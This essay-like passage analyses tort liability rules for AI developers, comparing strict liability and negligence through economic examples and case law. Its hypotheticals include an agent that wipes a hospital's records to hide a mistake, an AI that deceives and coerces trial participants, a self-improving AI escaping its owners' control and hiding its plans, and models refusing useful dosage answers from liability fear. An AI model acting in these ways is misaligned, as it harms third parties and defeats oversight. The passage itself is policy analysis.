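### When no further precaution is available

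The choice of rule matters more when more danger remains after people have taken care. In Shavell's example, it makes little difference if someone walks a friendly dog on a leash too often. But if the dog belongs to a vicious breed and may hurt someone even on a leash, the number of walks matters a good deal, and so does the decision to own that breed.

Suppose researchers find a reliable way to align the agent that also costs $10 million per deployment but reduces the expected harm to $1 million. A strictly liable developer now faces a total expected cost of $11 million per deployment, so it makes all four deployments, as it would under negligence.

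At the other extreme, suppose each deployment causes $70 million of expected harm whatever precautions the developer takes. A duty of care that covers only precautions then requires nothing, so the developer makes all four deployments, for a net loss to society of $78 million. Under strict liability it makes only the $100 million deployment, for a net gain of $30 million. Strict liability can't make the agent safer in this case, but it can still reduce the number of harmful deployments.

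Shavell's argument about activity levels is the best economic answer to the impossibility objection. Telling a developer to align its agent is no use if it can't, but it can still choose how widely to deploy the agent. For a model that might cause a disaster the first time anyone uses it, the important choice is whether to release it at all. The argument covers that choice too, because an activity level can be zero.

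A developer can also reduce its activity by waiting. Suppose postponing the $30 million deployment for six months would reduce its value to $27 million, but a new monitoring tool would by then cut the expected harm from $40 million to $10 million at no extra cost. Under negligence, the developer would earn $20 million by deploying now and $17 million by waiting, so it has no reason to wait. Under strict liability, it would lose $20 million by deploying now and earn $7 million by waiting. Weil's developer that waits for better tools would be making this kind of calculation.

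Strict liability can also give developers a stronger reason than negligence does to invent safety techniques. Shavell notes that under negligence, companies will tend to do too little research into safety technology if courts don't count it as part of due care. Weil makes the same argument about AI, expecting courts to ask only whether a developer followed well-established safety practices. In the example, a technique that cut the harm per deployment from $40 million to $10 million would save a strictly liable developer $60 million on the two deployments it already makes. It would also turn the $30 million deployment into one that earns $10 million, so the developer would pay up to $70 million for the technique. Under negligence, a developer that already meets its duty of care would save nothing in damages, and its discovery might lead courts to require a new precaution.

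Strict liability can also encourage precautions that are hard to prove necessary in court. Shavell gives the example of a construction company with an old crane. The company might not replace the crane under negligence, because an injured person would struggle to show that it needed a newer one. Under strict liability it would pay for any accident the old crane caused, so it has a reason to weigh the expected harm from accidents against the price of a new crane. Much of an AI developer's work is probably similar. A court can check whether the developer ran a standard test, but it would have trouble judging whether the engineers thought hard enough about an odd result.

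### Customers and victims

Customers, as well as the developer, determine how much an agent is used. When the injurer is a business, Shavell explains, liability works partly through the price. If taxi companies have to pay for injuries to pedestrians even when their drivers are careful, fares go up and people take fewer taxis. Suppose an agent costs $1 per task to run carefully and does an average of $2 of harm to strangers each time. Under negligence, competition might bring the price down to $1, and the billing firm would use the agent for a job worth $1.50. Under strict liability, the price would be about $3, so the firm would do that job another way or not at all. The firm would cut back without needing to know anything about the risk. A single price wouldn't reflect differences between tasks, though, and drafting a memo is much safer than deleting files on a network connected to a hospital.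 A developer that could tell the tasks apart would have a reason to charge more for the dangerous ones.

Some customers would look for a cheaper agent from a developer that American courts can't reach. Weil concedes that liability alone doesn't solve this problem, and thinks a treaty to enforce foreign judgments would help but may not be achievable.

The case for strict liability is weaker when the agent harms the person who bought it. If the billing firm knows that the agent sometimes deletes the files of firms that buy it, it will count that risk as part of the price. Shavell shows that if customers understand the risk correctly, a negligence rule can lead them to buy the right amount. If they underestimate it, they buy too much, as diners would eat out too often if they didn't realise how likely food poisoning was. The hospital, however, didn't buy the agent, so it can't protect itself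 by switching to a safer one.

Victims can change their activity levels too, and no liability rule is ideal for both sides. The developer and the hospital must each bear the whole loss if the developer is to choose the right number of deployments and the hospital the right number of records to keep on its network. They can't both do so under a liability rule, and Shavell proves that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can avoid the problem. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Here it makes sense to limit the developer's, since few people would want hospitals to keep fewer patient records so that AI companies can release more agents.

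Shavell thinks this helps to explain why courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals. The injurer is doing something distinctive and dangerous, while the victims are mostly going about their ordinary lives. Frontier AI seems to fit that description fairly well. But Shavell admits that his analysis doesn't explain why negligence is the main rule in most Western legal systems, since strict liability does better in his model at least as often as not. The reason may be something the model leaves out, such as the cost of the extra lawsuits under strict liability.

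### Why courts rarely judge how much people do

Negligence would control the amount of activity as well as strict liability does if courts counted doing too much of something as carelessness. Shavell thinks they usually don't because they lack the information to judge how much is too much. A court can decide that a driver should have slowed down for a bend, but to decide that he drove too many miles in a year, it would have to know how far he drove and what each trip was worth to him. In the four-deployment example, a court would have to work out each deployment's value to the developer and its expected harm before it could condemn the $30 million deployment and allow the $60 million one.

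Courts could instead reduce the activity by raising the standard of care, and Shavell shows that the ideal standard under negligence is probably higher for this reason. Suppose courts required $35 million of testing per deployment, even though the extra $25 million bought no additional safety. The developer would comply, because otherwise it would spend $10 million on care and expect to pay $40 million in damages. But it would make only the deployments worth $100 million and $60 million. Society would gain $10 million, which is better than the $2 million it gains when courts require only sensible precautions, but much worse than the $60 million it gains under strict liability, because the extra testing wastes $25 million on each of the two deployments.

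Courts sometimes make exceptions to their usual practice. Shavell suggests that a court may have enough information to do so if an activity is very dangerous despite all possible care and plainly brings little benefit. He quotes the Second Restatement's example of a narrow, badly kept mountain road. Using the road on an icy day may be negligent, however well someone drives, unless they have a very good reason to go that way.

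### Whether a careful release can be negligent

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether courts would treat the release of a frontier model like the decision to use the icy road. Weil expects them to treat it more like an ordinary car trip. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil thinks a court would likewise ask whether a developer used established alignment techniques, not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about alignment.

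Weil goes further in a July 2026 manuscript, writing that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on failures that nobody could have predicted or prevented (quoted in Ramakrishnan).

Ramakrishnan agrees about ordinary driving. If a truck driver takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier, and hits someone on the way, few judges would let a jury find the choice of route careless. But Ramakrishnan denies that releasing a dangerous model has to count as a decision about how much of an activity to do. One could describe it as releasing too many models or as taking too little care in releasing them, and Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural. Stephen Gilles argued in a 1992 article that many risky decisions fit either description.

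That seems right, and Shavell probably wouldn't object. He says the only important thing about the activity level is that courts leave it out of the standard of care. If courts did examine release decisions, his criticism of negligence wouldn't apply to those decisions. So the disagreement is about what courts will examine, which the labels can't settle.

Ramakrishnan relies partly on *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case from 1951 in which a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck Bessie Stone in the road near her house. One of the judges, Lord Reid, said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. He also thought it would be wrong to take account of how difficult the risk was to prevent. On that view, a defendant can't excuse a substantial risk by showing that nobody could reduce it, which is close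 to the principle Ramakrishnan needs. The case supports that principle, but the court didn't use it to hold the club liable. Stone lost because players had hit a ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the judges thought the risk too small to make the club careless.

Ramakrishnan's other main authority is *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision about a harmful diet drug. The court described a drug company's duty of care as a continuum that runs from giving a warning, to giving a stronger warning, to no longer selling the drug. The court allowed a negligence claim over the decision to sell to proceed, so *Lance* is better evidence than *Bolton* that negligence can cover such decisions. However, few AI agents would be as clearly harmful as a drug that nobody should take.

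Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes keep such claims from juries, either because the judges doubt their own competence or because they defer to ordinary social norms. For example, people accept the risks of driving, even for trips that would be hard to justify. Ramakrishnan argues that no similar norm permits a company to release a model with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour just because the behaviour is hard to predict. Jurors also don't learn the economists' distinction between activity and care. Under California's standard instructions, they decide whether a reasonably careful person would have done what the defendant did.

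This account is persuasive about how a jury might react today to a model that stole someone's property, but it may not hold in the future. If people get as used to new AI models as they are to cars, judges may start to treat each release like an ordinary car trip, and Weil's prediction would become more accurate.

Ramakrishnan found that no developer has yet pleaded impossibility. In the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Abungu (2026) expects that developers and operators of AI agents, by contrast, "will argue that they exercised reasonable care" and that they could not have imagined the outcome.

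The finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the family's complaint alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and a company accused of skipping precautions would be expected to answer that it took them. The case doesn't show what a developer would say if the claimant admitted that the developer's testing was excellent and challenged the decision to release the product. Even then, the developer could call its tests state of the art. That would imply that nobody could have done more, but the developer wouldn't have to say that its product was impossible to make safe.

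Ramakrishnan has the stronger legal argument. A court can find a release negligent even if the developer was careful, so Weil is wrong to say that negligence cannot apply there. Weil is more convincing that such findings will be rare, because a claimant would have to persuade a jury that a useful product's danger outweighed its benefits, and the developer would know much more about both.

If juries could reliably condemn the deployments worth $30 million and $12 million, the developer would make only the other two, as it would under strict liability. If juries are too lenient, it will make all four. Excessive severity is less of a problem, because a developer that expects a jury to condemn even its $60 million deployment can spend $10 million on care, pay the expected $40 million in damages and still profit. As Shavell notes, a company that would rather be negligent than meet a very high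 standard is in effect strictly liable. Punitive damages could change this by deterring deployments that were worth making.

Shavell reports an argument by the economist Mitchell Polinsky that too many companies may enter an industry even if courts set the right level of activity for each one. For example, ten AI developers might each make two releases that a jury would find reasonable, but the benefits might not justify all twenty. Under strict liability, a company deciding whether to enter would have to expect to pay for the harm from its own releases.

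Ramakrishnan's version of negligence also gives the developer less assurance than strict liability would if understood as a charge for harm, because a jury could later find the release itself negligent, as well as the precautions.

Even a perfectly informed jury would find nothing careless about the deployments worth $100 million and $60 million, so under negligence strangers would bear the $40 million of expected harm from each. Strict liability wouldn't prevent either deployment, because each is worth more than its expected harm. The argument for making the developer pay in these cases must rest on fairness to the people it harms and on giving it a reason to look for undiscovered precautions.

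## Benefits the developer is not paid for

Developers aren't paid for every benefit their agents produce, although the four-deployment example assumed they were. A clinic pays a fee for an agent that reads scans, but the patients' employers, who get healthy workers back sooner, pay the developer nothing. Customers may also gain more than they pay. Shavell gives the example of a railway that can't charge each passenger the most that passenger would pay, so a new service may be worth more to a town than it earns for the railway. An AI subscription sold to everyone at one price can likewise be worth more to customers than it earns for the developer. A developer that lets anyone download a model for free collects very little of the benefit.

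These uncollected gains are external benefits, and the strongest economic objection to strict liability rests on them. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its agents do but is paid for only part of the benefit, so it will deploy them too little.

### Lions in backyards and lions in zoos

In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, Hylton (2008) argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on how much people expose each other to similar risks, and on how much of an activity's risks and benefits fall on others. Strict liability fits activities whose external costs are well above their external benefits. If the two are roughly equal, negligence is better, because someone who ignores both $40 of harm and $40 of benefit to strangers makes the same choices as someone who counts both.

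Hylton's *Duty in Tort Law* (2006) compares keeping a lion in a backyard with running a zoo. A lion may hurt someone in either place, however careful its keeper is. The backyard lion does almost nothing for the neighbours, and the law makes its owner strictly liable. The public gains a good deal from a zoo, and some courts hold zoos liable only for negligence.

This theory offers an explanation for why negligence is the main rule in most Western legal systems, a question Shavell's model left open. If everyday activities such as driving benefit strangers about as much as they endanger them, the law has no reason to discourage those activities. But Hylton's evidence is uneven. The zoo cases support the theory well, because an animal is as dangerous in a zoo as in a backyard, yet the rule is different. Hylton also reads the case of the overflowing bathroom as sparing water supply from strict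 liability because of its social benefits, but the result can be explained by the fact that an ordinary bathroom isn't very dangerous.

Ramakrishnan applies the theory to general-purpose AI models. Like computers and the internet, these models have a vast range of uses, so they are especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for them. One example is a chatbot that helps doctors diagnose patients. If the chatbot states something plainly false, Ramakrishnan thinks it might be fair to make the developer pay without proof of carelessness. But the developer might withdraw the chatbot, which helps far more patients than it harms, if it also had to pay whenever a patient died after a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

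Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose eight of every 100 patients, and the chatbot corrects five of those mistakes but causes two new ones. Patients are better off overall. A strictly liable developer owes damages to the two patients its chatbot harmed but receives nothing for helping the other five beyond whatever fee the hospital paid.

### The four deployments again

In the original example, the deployments were worth $100 million, $60 million, $30 million and $12 million to the developer, and each cost $10 million in care and did $40 million of expected harm to strangers. Suppose each also gives other people $25 million of benefit that the developer can't charge for. The third deployment is now worth making, because its total benefit of $55 million exceeds its total cost of $50 million, but the fourth still isn't, because its total benefit is only $37 million.

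The external benefit doesn't change what the developer does, since it receives none of it. It still makes two deployments under strict liability and four under negligence. The gains to society, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

| External benefit per deployment | Best number of deployments | Gain under strict liability (two) | Gain under negligence (four) | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
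| 0 | 2 | 60 | 2 | 60 |
| 25 | 3 | 110 | 102 | 115 |
| 45 | 4 | 150 | 182 | 182 |

Negligence does better than strict liability once the external benefit exceeds $29 million per deployment. At $25 million, both rules lead to the wrong number of deployments, and strict liability does slightly better. At $45 million, negligence leads to exactly the right number, while strict liability results in a $32 million loss.

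So the ranking of the two rules depends on the size of the external benefit, which nobody has measured well. Ramakrishnan gives good reasons to expect the external benefit of AI models to be large, but those reasons don't show whether it is nearer to $25 million or $45 million in a case like this one. Even a reliable figure for the total value of AI wouldn't be enough to rank them. Strict liability stops the marginal deployments and leaves the most profitable ones in place, so a court would need to know what strangers gain from the marginal ones, and that could be small even if the total is enormous.

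The objection is much stronger against a statute that requires alignment. If a developer can be sure of complying only by releasing nothing, the whole $182 million is lost, whereas strict liability preserves $150 million of it.

### Subsidising the benefit

Shavell accepts that strict liability alone discourages activities with external benefits, but would correct this with a separate subsidy. Suppose each blasting job does $5,000 of harm and gives the community $1,000 of benefits that the blaster can't charge for, perhaps by employing people who would otherwise be out of work. The blaster's price should rise by $4,000 to reflect the net harm. Strict liability raises it by $5,000, and negligence doesn't raise it at all. If the government makes the blaster strictly liable and also pays it $1,000 per job, the price rises by $4,000.

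The same method works for the AI developer. When the external benefit is $45 million, a subsidy of $45 million per deployment turns the fourth deployment from an expected loss of $38 million into a gain of $7 million, so the developer makes it. When the external benefit is $25 million, a $25 million subsidy leads the developer to make three deployments, which neither liability rule achieves alone. But the government has to estimate the benefit correctly. If it pays $45 million per deployment when the true benefit is $25 million, the developer makes all four and society gains only $102 million, the same as under negligence.

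Weil also favours subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, and points out that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to them. He argues that excusing developers from paying for harm is a badly targeted subsidy. That criticism is persuasive, because under negligence the more harm a careful developer does, the more it saves. A deployment that does $70 million of unavoidable harm gets a bigger implicit subsidy than one that does $1 million, even if the safer one helps more people. The victims also fund this subsidy, whereas taxpayers would share the cost of a grant.

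Ramakrishnan replies that officials would struggle to work out the right subsidy even for cars, and would find it much harder for models whose uses nobody can predict. He also thinks legislatures are unlikely to create such a scheme soon, so courts should not impose strict liability expecting that they will.

This is a good argument against judges acting alone, since a judge can make the developer liable but can't subsidize it. Shavell himself says that without a subsidy, the better rule depends on the size of the harms and benefits. The argument is weaker against a legislature, which could put the liability and the subsidy in the same statute. A legislature would still have to estimate the benefit, but anyone who chooses negligence because of external benefits is also estimating them, though more roughly.

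### Over-cautious answers

Ramakrishnan's other reply is harder to answer. Even a developer with a generous subsidy has to decide how its model should respond to each kind of request, and the subsidy may be the same whatever it decides.

People ask chatbots how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Most of them want to avoid an overdose, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. Suppose a typical answer is worth $2 to the person asking and earns the developer 10 cents, because some customers would cancel their subscriptions if the model refused. Suppose also that one answer in ten million leads to a death for which a court would award $5 million, an average of 50 cents per answer. The answers are worth giving, since the $2 benefit to the user exceeds the 50 cents of expected harm. But if the developer is liable for every such death, it loses an average of 40 cents per answer,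 so it has a reason to make the model refuse. A grant for deploying the model doesn't help, because the developer receives it whether the model answers or not.

The same problem arises when someone asks for code that could also be used to attack a third party. A developer that must pay for any attack has a reason to refuse the request even when the person asking is probably harmless. It might also leave a whole market. Ramakrishnan suggests that chatbots for the general public carry more liability than equally profitable services for businesses, since some members of the public have mental health problems.

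The government could pay for each useful answer, but officials would have to decide which answers were useful. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for the dosage answers if a court agreed that giving them was reasonable. Ramakrishnan admits that lawsuits and mistaken verdicts could also make developers too cautious under negligence. But judges can dismiss weak negligence claims early, or rule that developers owe no duty of care in certain kinds of cases.

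A strictly liable developer might also find a better option than refusal, such as having the model ask a follow-up question or watch for signs of distress. Weil argues that external benefits justify relaxing liability only if making developers bear the risk would eliminate benefits that outweigh the harm it prevents, and if there is no more precise way to reward those benefits. If developers can cut the risk without making their models much less useful, liability mostly pushes them to do that.

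The dosage and code examples also involve customers harming themselves or others with the model's help, where the case for strict liability was already weak. A rule limited to accidents like the hospital's, in which an agent misbehaves on its own, would give the developer no reason to refuse dosage questions.

Strict liability might still make agents too timid. A developer that fears paying for deleted files could have its agent ask permission before deleting anything. But the billing firm would find this a nuisance and pay less for the agent, so the developer would bear much of the cost of excessive caution. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore strongest where the people who lose a useful answer have little effect on the developer's income, and weaker for agents that businesses buy to get work done.

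### Machines that can't pay for their damage

An older and blunter reply is that an activity that can't pay for its own damage ought to stop. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road had set fire to a haystack. The English Court of Appeal made the owner pay even though nobody had been careless. It said that if what the owner earns from a dangerous machine won't cover the damage, the machine "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

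The court's test counts only the owner's share of the benefit, so it gives the wrong economic answer whenever the external benefit is large enough. The fourth AI deployment fails the test because it earns $12 million and does $40 million of harm, but with an external benefit of $45 million it leaves society $17 million better off.

The court also said that the injured person should not bear the loss, and this part of its reasoning survives. American judges had taken the opposite view in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a New York case about a steam boiler that exploded and landed on a neighbour's property. They said that society must have factories, dams and railways, and that the neighbour is compensated by "the general good, in which he shares" (quoted in Hylton, 2024, *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*).

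External benefits are a reason for the public to support the developer, but they don't justify making the hospital provide that support. The hospital may benefit from AI like everyone else, but its share of the benefit is unlikely to be worth $40 million. Similarly, a government that takes someone's house to build a road has to pay the owner, however useful the road is.

Vaccines are the standard example of a useful product that liability drove from the market. They also protect people who haven't had them, so the manufacturer's income understates their value. In 1984 one American supplier of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough stopped taking new orders because it couldn't get affordable insurance, and doctors reported local shortages. At a congressional hearing, Representative Henry Waxman said the vaccine's price had risen by 2,000 percent in two years. Another manufacturer,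 Lederle, was charging $2.80 for a dose that cost 20 cents to make, and its president put liability at 30 to 40 percent of sales, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. That is roughly a dollar a dose, about five times the manufacturing cost.

Congress responded in 1986 with a federal programme to compensate children injured by vaccines. Lawsuits against suppliers of this vaccine fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, as Pink Sheet later reported, and the price fell below its 1986 level even with a new $4.56 tax.

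Liability may not have been the main reason vaccine manufacturers left the business, however. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, found that high fixed costs and competition over price and quality contributed to their departures. Vaccine makers also faced claims from people who used their products, which differ from a stranger's claim against an AI developer.

Congress responded to the shortage with a tax on each dose that pays for injured children's compensation. A pure negligence rule would have left those children to bear their own losses when nobody was careless. Under the tax, the cost of the injuries still falls on the product, but in a predictable amount. The vaccine makers' experience is therefore evidence more against unpredictable lawsuits than against making producers pay for the harm their useful products cause.

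Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* makes a broader historical argument, listing the COVID vaccine, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media as innovations that had some protection from liability. The list is suggestive, but it includes only successes, and some might have succeeded without the protection.

### Strict liability only for catastrophes

A legislature could try to avoid the problem by applying strict liability only to catastrophic harm and negligence law to everything else. A wrong diagnosis or a misused answer about dosage usually harms one person, so developers would have little reason to stop answering medical questions.

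Suppose $15 million of the $40 million of expected harm from each deployment comes from possible catastrophes, and the rest from smaller accidents. A careful developer then expects to pay $10 million for care and $15 million in damages, so it makes the first three deployments and skips the fourth. If the external benefit is $25 million, three is the ideal number. If it is $45 million, society gains $175 million, only $7 million less than the best result. But if there is no external benefit, society gains $40 million instead of the $60 million it would gain under full strict liability.

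Limiting strict liability to catastrophes works like a subsidy of $25 million per deployment, paid by the victims of smaller accidents. The hospital could easily be one of them, since a $40 million loss may not count as a catastrophe, in which case it would have to prove negligence.

Even if strict liability is limited to a narrow class of models, those models can still have external benefits, because some of the most dangerous abilities are also among the most useful. A model that can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid could help an attacker shut the grid down, or help its operators repair the flaws first. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing such a model openly might one day help defenders more than attackers, and that strict liability would then be hard to justify even for this narrow class. Whether it would is still an open question.

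Hylton's condition is easier to meet for catastrophes, though, because the expected harm can be so large. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion, and it would make sense to leave that loss out of the developer's calculations only if strangers gained a comparable amount from the release. A narrow rule therefore keeps strict liability where the objection from external benefits is weakest. But no developer could be relied on to pay $1 trillion, and Hyperdimensional warns that managers tend to put risks of that size aside instead of spending money to reduce them.

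## Harms too large to be paid for

Liability can influence a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court awards, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million considering building a nuclear power station. An accident there could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build the station when it shouldn't, and spend too little on making it safe.

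In the earlier notation, a strictly liable company that can pay for an accident minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of its care plus the expected harm. If its assets, A, are smaller than L, it minimises x + p(x)A instead.

### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion catastrophe

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The chance of this is 2 percent unless the developer adopts one of three safety regimes. In millions of dollars, its options under strict liability are:

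| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Total cost to society | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 5 | 205 |

Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one costs $40 million more and saves society $1 billion in expected harm. But it saves the developer only $25 million, because the developer can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. The developer therefore stays with the basic regime, although society would be best off with the comprehensive one.

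The developer also releases too much. Under strict liability it will release any model that earns it more than $60 million, even though each release costs society about $2 billion. If it could pay the full $200 billion, it would adopt the comprehensive regime and release only models that earn it more than $400 million. As it is, the developer has little reason to withhold a model it can't improve, or to release it less widely, although strict liability was supposed to give it one.

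A developer would need more than $8 billion at stake to choose the advanced regime, and more than $37.5 billion to choose the comprehensive one. Some frontier developers belong to companies worth far more than that. However, much of an AI company's value is expected future profit, which could vanish along with its reputation. A company can also put a risky model in a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay in such cases, and Shavell lists this among the possible remedies.

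### Whether negligence does better

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence. Taking proper care removes a company's liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million and owes nothing if the catastrophe happens. Its total expected cost with the basic regime is $60 million, so it chooses the advanced one, and the cost to society falls from $2,010 million to $1,050 million.

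Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on these figures the incentive is too small. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so it won't spend $200 million to escape liability. If the court required the comprehensive regime, the developer would do best to adopt the basic one anyway. The court would get better precautions by requiring less.

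The usual disadvantage of negligence is that a careful developer ignores the harm that remains despite its care. Here that makes little difference, because the developer would release any model worth more than $50 million under negligence, compared with $60 million under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability may weaken the influence of a company's lawyers. Under negligence, the top lawyer can tell managers that better testing offers some protection against bankruptcy. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, so businesspeople and programmers may make more of the decisions without legal advice.

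This holds only if the developer knows roughly what a jury will accept. Suppose a jury would never excuse the basic regime but might excuse the advanced one. The advanced regime is then cheaper only if the developer thinks its chance of being excused is above 60 percent. No developer could be that confident about alignment, because experts disagree about which precautions work, and jurors who have just lived through a $200 billion catastrophe may be hard to persuade that the company was careful. A jury might instead excuse the basic regime because every other developer used it, and the developer would then spend $10 million and owe nothing.

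The difficulty is worse under the version of negligence that Ramakrishnan prefers, in which either a jury can find the developer careless from a serious malfunction alone, or the developer has to prove that it was careful. Ramakrishnan says this leaves the developer a small but meaningful chance of escaping liability. If that chance is 10 percent, the advanced regime would cost the developer $72.5 million on average, so it would still choose the basic one. Negligence is therefore better than strict liability for some companies near bankruptcy, but only if courts can recognise good precautions.

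Shavell's comparison also assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence does. This is probably because a company facing ruin would lose the money anyway if the accident happened, so spending it on safety is slightly cheaper. But with a 0.5 percent chance of ruin, the advanced regime becomes only $250,000 cheaper, which does not change the outcome in Ramakrishnan's example.

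### Harm after which nobody can sue

Some disasters would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, or no court to hear one. Weil calls these harms, such as human extinction and the collapse of the legal system, practically non-compensable, along with losses too large for any company or insurer to pay. In the interview with Filan, he put the limit of existing insurance policies at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so that would cover about 1,000 deaths.

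Weil's most extreme example is a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. With about 8 billion people alive, the risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion at the regulators' figure of $10 million per life, without counting anyone who would have been born later. The company's owners would die too, so they have some reason to worry, but no court could make them pay for anyone else's death.

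### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making companies pay for such harms before they happen. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that suggests something much worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the worse outcome. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial might deceive and coerce people into taking part. Participants who fell ill could sue, and the court could add punitive damages because the company that deployed the system probably couldn't have been sure the harm would be so limited.

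The size of the extra award follows from what the developer ought to expect to pay. Suppose a release has a probability p of causing an uncompensable loss of U, so the expected loss is pU. The developer can pay for this risk only if a related, compensable accident happens, which has probability q. If the court then adds an award E, the developer expects to pay qE. For this to equal pU, the award has to be:

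E = pU/q

Suppose the agent that wiped the hospital's records did so to hide a mistake, and experts testify that releasing it carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. If the chance of an accident like the hospital's was 1 in 10, the extra award is $1 billion, on top of the $40 million for the records. Before the release, the developer's expected payment from the extra award would be $100 million, equal to the expected loss from the disaster.

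Weil's own formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), is more general because it divides the money among several plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected uncompensable harm, or pU. CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uncompensable risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries. If the hospital's accident is the only one possible, CP is $40 million, CT is a tenth of that, or $4 million, and EP equals EA. S is then $100 million × 10, or $1 billion, which equals pU/q.

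But Weil also suggests that estimating CT would mostly mean working out how much harm the system had done. That would make CT $40 million and the hospital's extra award only $100 million, so the developer would expect to pay $10 million for a $100 million risk. Weil's numerical version of the clinical trial has the same problem. In it, a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil divides the expected loss of $2 billion among the participants, which gives each $20 million in punitive damages. That is enough only if such a lawsuit was certain. If its chance was 1 in 10, each participant would need $200 million for the developer's expected payment to cover the whole risk.

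### Testing the proposal

The rarer the smaller accident, the larger the award has to be, and eventually the developer can't pay the award either, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve. In the hospital example, a developer with $5 billion could just pay the award if the chance of the smaller accident was 2 percent. If the chance was 0.5 percent, the award would be $20 billion and the developer would go bankrupt. Its expected payment would be $25 million, for a risk with an expected harm of $100 million. Insurance might not help, because many policies exclude punitive damages and some states forbid insuring against them.

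Ramakrishnan's developer would be in a worse position. Under the basic regime, its expected uncompensable harm is about $2 billion, so a $5 billion company could pay the award only if a smaller accident were at least 40 percent likely.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without preventing the catastrophe. Dividing the award by q deals with this as long as the developer can pay. If the developer halves the chance of an accident like the hospital's but does nothing about the catastrophe, the award doubles, so its expected payment for the catastrophe stays the same. But once the award exceeds the developer's assets, each small accident it prevents also saves it from paying for the larger risk. The same is true however wealthy the developer is if the award isn't divided by q.

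Weil concedes that liability won't be enough if companies can be confident that small accidents are unlikely. The most frightening AI system might be one that behaves perfectly until nobody can stop it. Weil replies that slightly different versions of such a system would probably fail more visibly, and that a developer can't know beforehand which version it has. This is plausible for clumsy or impatient agents, but less so for very capable ones.

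Chen analyzes an economic model of AI products that can cause both ordinary and extreme accidents. Making producers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can increase social welfare, even if it reduces research. But when research can specifically target the extreme risk, no liability rule in the model achieves the ideal result, and regulation can do better.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that took every known precaution would owe none. They also limit the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The hospital's extra award is 25 times its compensation, and the clinical trial's is 200 times. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages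 to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil's awards are almost entirely for the risk to such people, though a court might treat a risk differently from an injury.

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says these changes are a lot to ask of judges and finds no precedent for basing punitive damages on risks that never materialised. The claim about precedent may be slightly too strong. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm, although that defendant had acted in bad faith. Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed, and a statute would at least warn developers in advance.

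### Foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler formula. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson's *Foom Liability* argues that for each disaster like this there should be many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners have to pay more the closer the miss, they will also work harder to avoid the disaster. Under his proposal, an owner would be strictly liable for:

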